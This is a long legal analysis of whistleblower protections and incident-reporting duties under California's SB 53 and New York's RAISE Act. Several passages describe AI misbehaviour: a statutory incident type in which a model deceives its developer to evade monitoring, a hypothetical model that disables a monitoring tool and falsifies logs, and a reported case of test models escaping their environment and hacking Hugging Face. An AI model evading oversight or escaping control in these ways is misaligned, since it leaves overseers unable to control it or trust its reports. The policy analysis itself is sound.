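# Whistleblower protection and incident reporting in SB 53 and the RAISE Act: the limit to catastrophic risk

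## The two laws and how whistleblower protection works

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both require the companies that build these models to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report certain incidents to the state. SB 53 also bars those companies from punishing certain employees who report danger. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since enacted a third, similar law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the state acts as possible models for a federal statute.

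Much in the two acts depends on the defined term "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Employees of AI companies also see other kinds of harm, such as a hiring model that scores applicants of one race lower or an app that leaks what its users typed. Whether the law protects an employee who reports such harm depends partly on these two acts but mostly on older statutes that do not mention AI.

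### Why an employee needs a statute

Employment in the United States is usually at will. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. Firing an engineer for warning about a model is therefore unlawful only if a statute or court-made rule forbids it, even if the warning was true.

Contracts can also silence people, including former employees. The best-known case in the industry came to light at OpenAI in May 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing it for life and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's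 chief executive, replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Within days, the company released most former employees from the ban on criticism and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

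One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that press coverage made OpenAI back down and that the law offered him little help.

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the limits and dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments. They said this left staff among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except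 the companies. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

The signatories listed risks ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities, to manipulation and misinformation, to human extinction. They asked for freedom to raise "risk-related concerns" about any of these risks. The state legislators who later took up the subject wrote rules mainly for the most severe risks.

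Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The case is much weaker evidence of retaliation than the exit agreements, whose terms OpenAI admitted. It is still useful because her concern was a danger to consumers, and because a lawsuit over such a firing could depend on which side has to prove the employer's motive. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) has since cited newer firings at OpenAI as a reason to distrust self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and writes as an advocate.

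### Five questions for any whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes vary considerably, but each must settle the same five questions, and a worker needs a favorable answer to all five to be protected.

- Whom does the law protect? It may cover employees only, or also contractors, applicants and people who have left. An early draft of the RAISE Act covered contractors as well as employees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).
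- For reports about what? Some laws protect reports of illegal conduct, some also protect reports of danger. The subject comes with a test of belief. Under the common test, "reasonable cause to believe," a reporter who turns out to be wrong keeps the protection if the belief was reasonable on the facts known at the time.
- Made to whom? A law may protect a report to a regulator and leave the same report to a newspaper unprotected. The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted access to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and to the public for as long as no adequate anonymous channel existed.
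- Against which acts? Retaliation means firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report. OpenAI's exit agreement threatened people's equity after they had left, so a law that banned only dismissal would have missed it.
- With what remedy? A worker may be able to win back the job, or lost pay, or a court order that stops the punishment while the case runs. The burden of proof belongs here as well, because employers rarely write down that they fired someone for speaking up.

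A report that meets the law's conditions on subject, recipient and belief is a protected disclosure.

### Which companies the two acts cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. A committee analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and a light-touch law based on transparency. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

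New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that adopted much of the Californian wording, according to MultiState. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025 and the agreed rewrite, chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, on March 27, 2026. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because of this compromise, the key definitions in the two acts match almost word for word.

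Both acts classify companies by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

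Every frontier developer must report certain incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large ones must also publish and follow a full safety framework. The enforcement rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) compare as follows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
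| Who sues for civil penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No |

In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that crosses the computing threshold but has little revenue must report incidents, but it faces no fine under either act for failing to do so. New York's new office can separately charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its main owners.

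There is no official list yet of the companies that the acts cover. New York's office will have to publish a list of the large developers that have filed their statements. SB 53 requires no such register, and the companies themselves know best how much computing power they have used. For now, the available evidence is what companies have published. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and counted itself among the frontier developers. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices align with the Californian act and with EU rules. By July 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

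Those five are the best working answer for late 2026, and a count from early in the year that named only OpenAI and xAI is out of date. A published framework only indicates how a company interprets its own status, and other developers may have met the law's definition without announcing it. The definitions could also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the decisions California faces as it implements the law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, with a preference for tests that outsiders can check.

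### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition has three parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

First, the possible harm must be large: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer will contribute materially to such harm by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. Because the definition concerns risk, it can be met before anyone has died.

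The harm must also arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the act is a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft (theft by false pretense included) if a human did it;
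- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people can already find in much the same form in a public source other than a foundation model (the statutory name for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model's own contribution was not material.

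Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong medical advice to thousands of users, and sixty of them die over a year. The toll is above 50, but the deaths follow from many separate conversations. Neither act defines "single incident," so a lawyer might argue that one faulty update to the model was the incident. The argument would probably still fail because bad advice is not on the list of conduct. Discrimination by a hiring model does not even meet the threshold of harm.

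High thresholds are common in American bills. All the current state bills that CSIS compared set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the European Union also counts violations of rights. New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act lowered the number from the 100 deaths or serious injuries in the bill that the legislature first passed.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The definition that governs whistleblowers, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, refers to a foundation model instead of a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore also report a risk from a smaller model.

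### A company's duty and an employee's right

A company owes its duty to report to the state. An event triggers the duty, managers carry it out, and the state can seek a fine if a large developer fails to comply. An employee's right to report protects the worker against the employer. It depends on what the worker reasonably believes, often before anything has gone wrong, and it is useful only if the law deters retaliation. A company could file every incident report on time and still fire the analyst who thought it should have reported more, and the duty to report would give that analyst no claim.

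Both acts require companies to report incidents, but only SB 53 contains a whistleblower clause. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. The clause also connects whistleblower protection to incident reporting, because a covered employee may report that the company has broken the act, for instance by hiding an incident. New York's legislators dropped their clause because, as Bores explained, his office believed that state labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislature called whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency". New York's legislature copied the findings on either side of that sentence into its own preamble but left the sentence out.

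An employee in New York has two ways to report a concern. Under both acts, any member of the public may report a critical safety incident, a term that covers the four kinds of event that companies themselves must report. In September 2026, New York's attorney general also urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity helps only until the employer works out who made the report, and the RAISE Act itself does not forbid a company from firing an employee for using either route. The act leaves existing rights and remedies intact, so a New York employee's protection has to come from other law.

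## Whom SB 53 protects, and for which reports

SB 53's whistleblower protections are in two sections of the California Labor Code, section 1107 for the definitions and section 1107.1 for the rights. The sections form their own chapter, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* lists under the heading "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models".

The central rule is subdivision (a) of section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in full. It forbids any frontier developer, large or small, from retaliating against a covered employee for disclosing information to certain recipients, or from adopting a rule, policy or contract that prevents such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer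 has violated the chapter of SB 53 that sets out developers' transparency and reporting duties.

### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes damage.

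SB 53 is unusual in making protection depend on a worker's job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, states that most existing whistleblower protections apply to all of an organization's employees. Early drafts of SB 53 covered every employee, as well as contractors, officers and board members. Winshell, writing in the San Francisco Public Press, traced the narrower coverage to amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill.

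The number of people the final wording covers depends on how a court reads "responsible". LawAI, a legal research institute, describes broad and narrow readings in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. On a broad reading, the definition could include a substantial share of a company's staff, because anyone who works on information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading, it includes only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the definition likely covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, takes the narrower view that the definition excludes employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents.

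Four kinds of worker show where the readings part.

A security engineer who guards the servers that hold the model weights has a good claim to protection. Preventing theft is the engineer's job, and a theft that causes damage is a critical safety incident. The definition does not mention teams or job titles, so it gives little support here to the narrow reading, which would exclude the engineer for working outside the safety team.

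A fairness researcher who tests whether a model treats racial groups differently is probably not covered under either reading, because SB 53 does not define any critical safety incident in terms of discrimination. The same researcher would probably be covered if they also tested for weapons risks.

The product manager is a harder case. Setting a launch date doesn't obviously count as managing safety risk, but deciding whether to ship a model that failed a safety test arguably does. Much could depend on how the company writes the job description and the launch procedure.

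The section protects only employees, so it excludes contracted red-teamers, outsiders whom a company pays to attack a model and find its weaknesses, even though they do the work that the definition describes. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and that a contractor who works full time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat the relationship as employment. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note for employers, also points to California's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers. It suggests that developers make sure their contractors adopt compliant practices too.

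SB 53 protects an employee only if the report is covered as well as the job, as a recent lawsuit illustrates. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), xAI fired the engineer Devin Kim on September 15, 2025, after he had complained for months about the safety of its chatbot Grok. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks later, so Kim's lawyers rely on older law, chiefly section 1102.5. The complaint gives only one side's account, but the facts it alleges are a useful test of the newer section.

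In January 2025, when Kim was leading xAI's research tools, he warned that Grok could help users make bioweapons. SB 53 would probably have covered the subject of that warning, but Kim might not have counted as a covered employee in that job. In July he moved full time to the safety team, where he helped to collect data on catastrophic risks, and he would then have been a covered employee on almost any reading. But the report he was preparing to present when xAI fired him concerned Grok's discrimination against certain racial groups, and section 1107.1 does not protect a report of bias as such, even if a covered employee makes it.

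### Reports of danger

California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct. Section 1107.1 also protects a covered employee who reports a danger even if no law is being broken. State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, called this a bold new step. But the San Francisco Public Press pointed out that California already protects health-care workers who report unsafe conditions that may not violate any law.

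The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that every part of that definition is met: the scale of harm, the single incident and the listed conduct. The danger must also be a specific and substantial one to public health or safety. The health or safety requirement could exclude some reports even when the risk is catastrophic. A model that stole $2 billion from banks without human supervision would fit the definition of catastrophic risk, but a court might not regard the theft as a danger to anyone's health or safety.

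LawAI reads SB 53 as treating a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report. Strictly, 50 would also be too few, because the definition requires more than 50. But the count includes serious injuries, and an accident that killed 49 people would very likely seriously injure at least two more. The outcome of a risk is also uncertain, so an employee whose best estimate is 49 deaths may reasonably believe that there is a material chance of 60. The threshold therefore matters less in close cases than the number suggests. It clearly excludes a fault that might kill five people, whereas New York's general law, LawAI notes, covers significant harm to even one person.

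An employee who reports a danger under SB 53 needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy overstated this burden in telling the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove that the risk would cause the required damage. Still, the employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing if a court will find the belief reasonable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a "substantial and specific danger," the similar wording in federal law, may be difficult to prove because experts disagree about AI risks and can rarely tell in advance when or how they will materialize. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely.

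The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI concludes that an attack directed by a human is outside the definition, however large. That is clearly right if a criminal picks the targets and approves each step. It is less clear if the criminal types a single instruction and leaves the model to work alone for a week, since giving an instruction is not the same as supervising the work. The definition has no such condition for weapons, so expert-level help in making a biological weapon counts even if a person asked for it.

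CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, reads the protection more broadly. Its examples of protected employees are a security analyst who finds that someone is exploiting a model to launch automated attacks on critical infrastructure, and an engineer who notices that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload the transformers and cause over $1 billion in damage. Whether the analyst is protected depends on how much the attackers supervise the model. The engineer's protection is doubtful, because a model that makes a costly mistake is not helping with a weapon, committing a listed crime or evading control. If the engineer works for the electricity company, section 1107.1 does not apply unless that company is a frontier developer. CEB also names the wrong state agency as the recipient of incident reports, so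 its broad reading deserves little weight.

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the conduct listed in the statute. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this triggered California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state itself considered the hack to be below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But an employee's earlier warning about the danger could still have qualified for protection, because escape from the developer's control and an unsupervised cyberattack are both on the list. A covered employee who warned that the models could break out would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a breakout might cause harm on the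 required scale and endanger public health or safety, even though the eventual damage was far smaller.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity creates another gap. Luskin compares such activity to the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. An employee who believes a lawful military use of a model could kill hundreds has no protection under the danger rule.

### Reports that the company broke the act

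A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter, and no threshold of harm applies. LawAI's examples include a large developer making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to follow its own published safety framework, or changing the framework without publishing a justification. They also include a developer of any size releasing a model without the required transparency report or failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

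The limits on who qualifies matter much less here, because SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report the same violations under section 1102.5. The fairness researcher and the product manager could both report that their employer had hidden an incident, if they met that section's conditions.

An employee may not know whether the company has filed an incident report, since these reports go to the state and may never become public. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has not filed one is protected even if it has. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they file.

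Most of the duties in the chapter concern catastrophic risk or critical safety incidents. A company does not breach these duties merely by concealing evidence of biased hiring scores, and an employee who reports the concealment has to rely on other laws for protection.

### Whether harm must come first

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison with other laws lists SB 53 as "Not protected" before harm occurs. When the newspaper asked Wiener about this in November 2025, he said, "I think it would be before or after."

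The text supports Wiener. Section 1107.1 does not use the term "critical safety incident", although the newspaper took the four kinds of incident, three of which do require actual harm, to be the list of things an employee may report. In section 1107, as the California Legislature enacted it, the term helps to define a covered employee by describing the employee's job. Someone whose job is to prevent a loss of control is therefore covered even when nothing has gone wrong. What that person may report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes harm that has not yet happened, or on a violation, which may have hurt nobody.

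The criticism holds for smaller harms. Suppose a model controlling a delivery robot could escape its operators' control and injure a pedestrian. One likely injury is not a catastrophic risk, so the danger rule does not protect an employee who warns about it. If the robot does injure someone through a loss of control, the developer must report the incident to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer doesn't, the employee can report that failure. For harm on this scale, SB 53 usually protects employees only after someone has been hurt, and only if the company then breaks the reporting rule. LawAI criticizes the same gap, noting that the act does not protect employees who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident.

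### Who may receive a report

Section 1107.1 protects a disclosure to any of four recipients:

- the Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General. This should matter little in practice, because the US Attorney General is surely a federal authority. The uncertainty about Congress is more serious, because the act does not define "federal authority" and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that the term clearly includes a member of Congress.

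Employees could overlook the requirement that an internal investigator also be a covered employee. According to the complaint, Kim sent his written findings on bias to xAI's legal department. Reporting to the legal department is natural, but a lawyer who does not supervise the employee and has no responsibility for safety risk may not be a permitted recipient under section 1107.1.

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. LawAI calls this unusual but notes that an employee can report a violation of law to the office under section 1102.5, since the office is a government agency.

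Section 1107.1 also does not protect an employee who takes a warning to the press, outside researchers or the general public, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have ignored it.

It is also unclear what the authorities would do with a report. LawAI observes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a catastrophic risk involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, which gives them some confidentiality. Luskin notes that the Attorney General's published reports must also omit information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But LawAI found no general duty requiring the agencies to keep a whistleblower's identity secret.

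### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

Section 1107.1 bans contracts that prevent these disclosures. It also forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. This second ban is broader because it includes reports of illegal conduct unrelated to catastrophic risk. For example, a covered employee cannot sign away the right to report unlawful discrimination to a government agency.

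OpenAI's old exit agreement would have been only partly unlawful under these rules. The company could not have used it to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, but Section 1107.1 would not have affected the ban on criticizing OpenAI in public. The definition of covered employee does not mention people who have left, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who receives such an agreement when leaving. The San Francisco Public Press objected that SB 53 does not mention the loss of equity. But Section 1107.1 does not list any retaliatory acts, and a court could treat canceling an employee's equity because of a protected report as retaliation.

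Every frontier developer must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can keep a notice on display in the workplace, give an equivalent notice to new hires and repeat it periodically for remote staff. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and obtain an acknowledgment. Unlike a workplace display, individual notices require the company to decide which employees are covered, and it would later struggle to deny that a recipient was.

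Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report anonymously about either protected subject. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

An employee needs only a good-faith, or honest, belief to use the anonymous reporting channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Suppose an analyst honestly but carelessly misreads a test log and reports a danger that no competent colleague would have seen in it. The analyst has used the channel properly, but if the company identifies the analyst and fires them for the report, section 1107.1 may provide no claim. LawAI points out this mismatch and adds that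 companies will probably be able to identify many anonymous reporters, especially if few people have access to the channel. The act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

LawAI also asks what makes a process "reasonable". People might avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint.

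A company can offer more than the act requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's commitment to let employees report noncompliance anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". The commitment is not limited to safety staff, and the paper calls it clear but light on details. If a large developer puts such a promise in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, breaking the promise might violate the act.

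### Remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the state. The National Law Review contrasts this private right with the rest of the act, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

The burden of proof favors the employee, who must show only that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, not the main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is hard to meet for an employer that gives a different explanation for a firing, as OpenAI did when it dismissed a safety executive in January 2026. But the rule applies only to reports that section 1107.1 protects, and a concern about child safety would not normally qualify unless the company had also broken the act.

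During the case, the employee can ask the court for an injunction ordering the company to stop the retaliation. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. When deciding whether temporary relief is just, it must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

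A court may also award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins, which matters to someone who has lost a salary and faces an employer with far more money for lawyers. But Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so an employee who has signed one may have to bring the claim before a private arbitrator.

The state's penalty for retaliation is small. According to LawAI, the Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, while the maximum for other violations of SB 53 is $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that revenue. If anything deters a large developer from retaliating, it will be the prospect of a lawsuit, so it matters what damages a whistleblower can recover.

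Section 1107.1 does not mention damages, back pay or reinstatement. Luskin expects this omission to lead to litigation over what an employee can recover. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer, and LawAI also assumes they can.

The view that damages are available seems stronger. The section refers to civil actions brought under it, and its remedies are cumulative with those "available under all other laws of this state". California courts already recognize a claim for wrongful discharge when a firing violates public policy. Luskin questions whether that savings clause includes court-made claims of this kind, but thinks the claim already gives employees in California's AI industry significant rights without the burdens of SB 53. A plaintiff bringing such a claim can seek lost pay and benefits, compensation for emotional distress,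 and punitive damages, as Kim did.

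## Which incidents companies must report to the states

Among the violations that a covered employee may report under SB 53 is a company's failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both limit the term to four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
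- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Californian wording, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's text of the rewritten RAISE Act are nearly identical.

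### How much harm an incident requires

Companies must report a theft of weights or a loss of control if it injures even one person, however slightly, so the reporting duty covers more than catastrophes. It is still narrow, because an injury counts only if it results from interference with the weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk, and most of the ways software hurts people involve none of these.

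A developer may have to report a model's deception even if it harms no one. Suppose a model doing routine coding work inside the company turns off a monitoring tool and writes false entries in the log. The developer must report this if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The developer would not have to report the same behavior in a test designed to see whether the model would cheat its monitors.

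It is less clear when a catastrophic risk has "materialized". On a strict reading, more than 50 people must have died or been seriously injured, or property damage must have exceeded $1 billion. On a looser reading, any harm is enough if it came from an event that could foreseeably have reached that scale, so an unsupervised cyberattack that killed three people but might have killed sixty would qualify. The strict reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "materialized". The two readings differ most over near-catastrophes, from which a regulator could learn the most.

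SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in the Labor Code section that determines who is a covered employee. That definition also includes thefts of model weights that result in property damage. Suppose thieves copy a model and use it to destroy a retailer's records, but nobody is hurt. Preventing such a theft is part of a security engineer's job, so the engineer is a covered employee. But the company has no duty to report the theft to the state, so failing to report it is not a violation that the engineer could expose.

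Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California weakened its bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and that the final text requires companies to report hacking only when it causes physical harm. His comparison with a stricter New York bill is now out of date, because New York adopted the same limit in its 2026 rewrite.

### Deadlines and recipients

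The procedures differ more than the definitions do.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Open to public-records requests | No | No |
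| Annual summaries begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Following a federal standard instead | Possible, with no duty to copy reports to the state | Possible, with copies to the state at the same time |

A committee analysis for the California Assembly counted the 15-day reporting deadline from the incident. The enacted section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts it from when the developer discovers the incident. If a theft of model weights went unnoticed for six months, the report would be due six months later under the enacted section than under the committee's analysis.

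New York's deadline is shorter and harder to postpone. Suppose a developer sees good evidence on March 1 that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt, and its investigators confirm this on March 5. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the report is due on March 4, because the evidence already supported a reasonable belief on March 1. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 5, which would give it until March 20. New York's reference to a reasonable belief would have almost no effect if the 72 hours ran from the developer's formal determination, as a developer might argue because the section mentions both starting points. Any company could then delay the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Both states allow amended reports, so a company can file early and correct the details later.

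The 24-hour rule is stricter, but it applies only when the danger comes from an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that its chatbot is encouraging a user to commit suicide, neither act requires it to alert anyone, even though the risk of death is imminent. When the rule applies, the company must alert whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects ordinary reports. The acts do not specify whether this alert replaces the ordinary report, so a cautious company would file both.

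Ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Each report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public use the same mechanism and must supply the same information. A parent or an outside researcher may struggle to explain why an incident qualifies when the definition depends on what happened inside the company. An employee could explain this more easily, but SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected disclosures, and New York's act protects no one from retaliation. Both offices must review reports from developers and may, but need not, review reports from the public.

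Large frontier developers must also send the states confidential summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California's requirement appears in the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. New York requires a summary every three months unless its office agrees to another schedule. These summaries can alert a state to a dangerous model before its release, but they cover only catastrophic risk.

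### Who sees the reports

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or an injured person cannot use such a request to find out whether a company reported an event.

California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They may share reports that covered employees make under the whistleblower chapter on the same terms, so federal officials may read what an employee sends to the state's Attorney General. New York's office has wide discretion to share incident reports with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

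The public gets an annual summary at most. California's will contain anonymized, combined information about the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so it could omit a report from a member of the public that the office hasn't reviewed. New York's must also include any changes to the law that that state's office recommends. Because the laws cover perhaps five companies, both offices may have to leave out a good deal to keep the information anonymous.

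### Following a federal standard

Either state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for state reporting. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. To use the substitute, a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard then violates the state act. Guidance that is voluntary under federal law could therefore become binding on a company that chose it.

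The option of federal reporting in place of state reporting has become less theoretical. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put a senior defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in the training of advanced models. Whether any of this could replace state reporting depends on how closely the final process matches the states' rules. If it qualified, New York would still receive a copy of each report, while California might receive nothing directly.

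### Why bias, leaks and harm to one person normally fall outside

A developer would not have to report that its hiring model scores applicants of one race lower. The applicants lose jobs, but none suffers bodily injury, and the developer still controls the model. Even if the model hid the bias from the developer's monitoring, the developer would have to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

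A leak of users' conversations is not a critical safety incident either, because the rule on unauthorized access covers only model weights. This holds even if a hacker copies millions of intimate chats. If the hacker also stole the weights, the attack would qualify only if someone was injured as a result.

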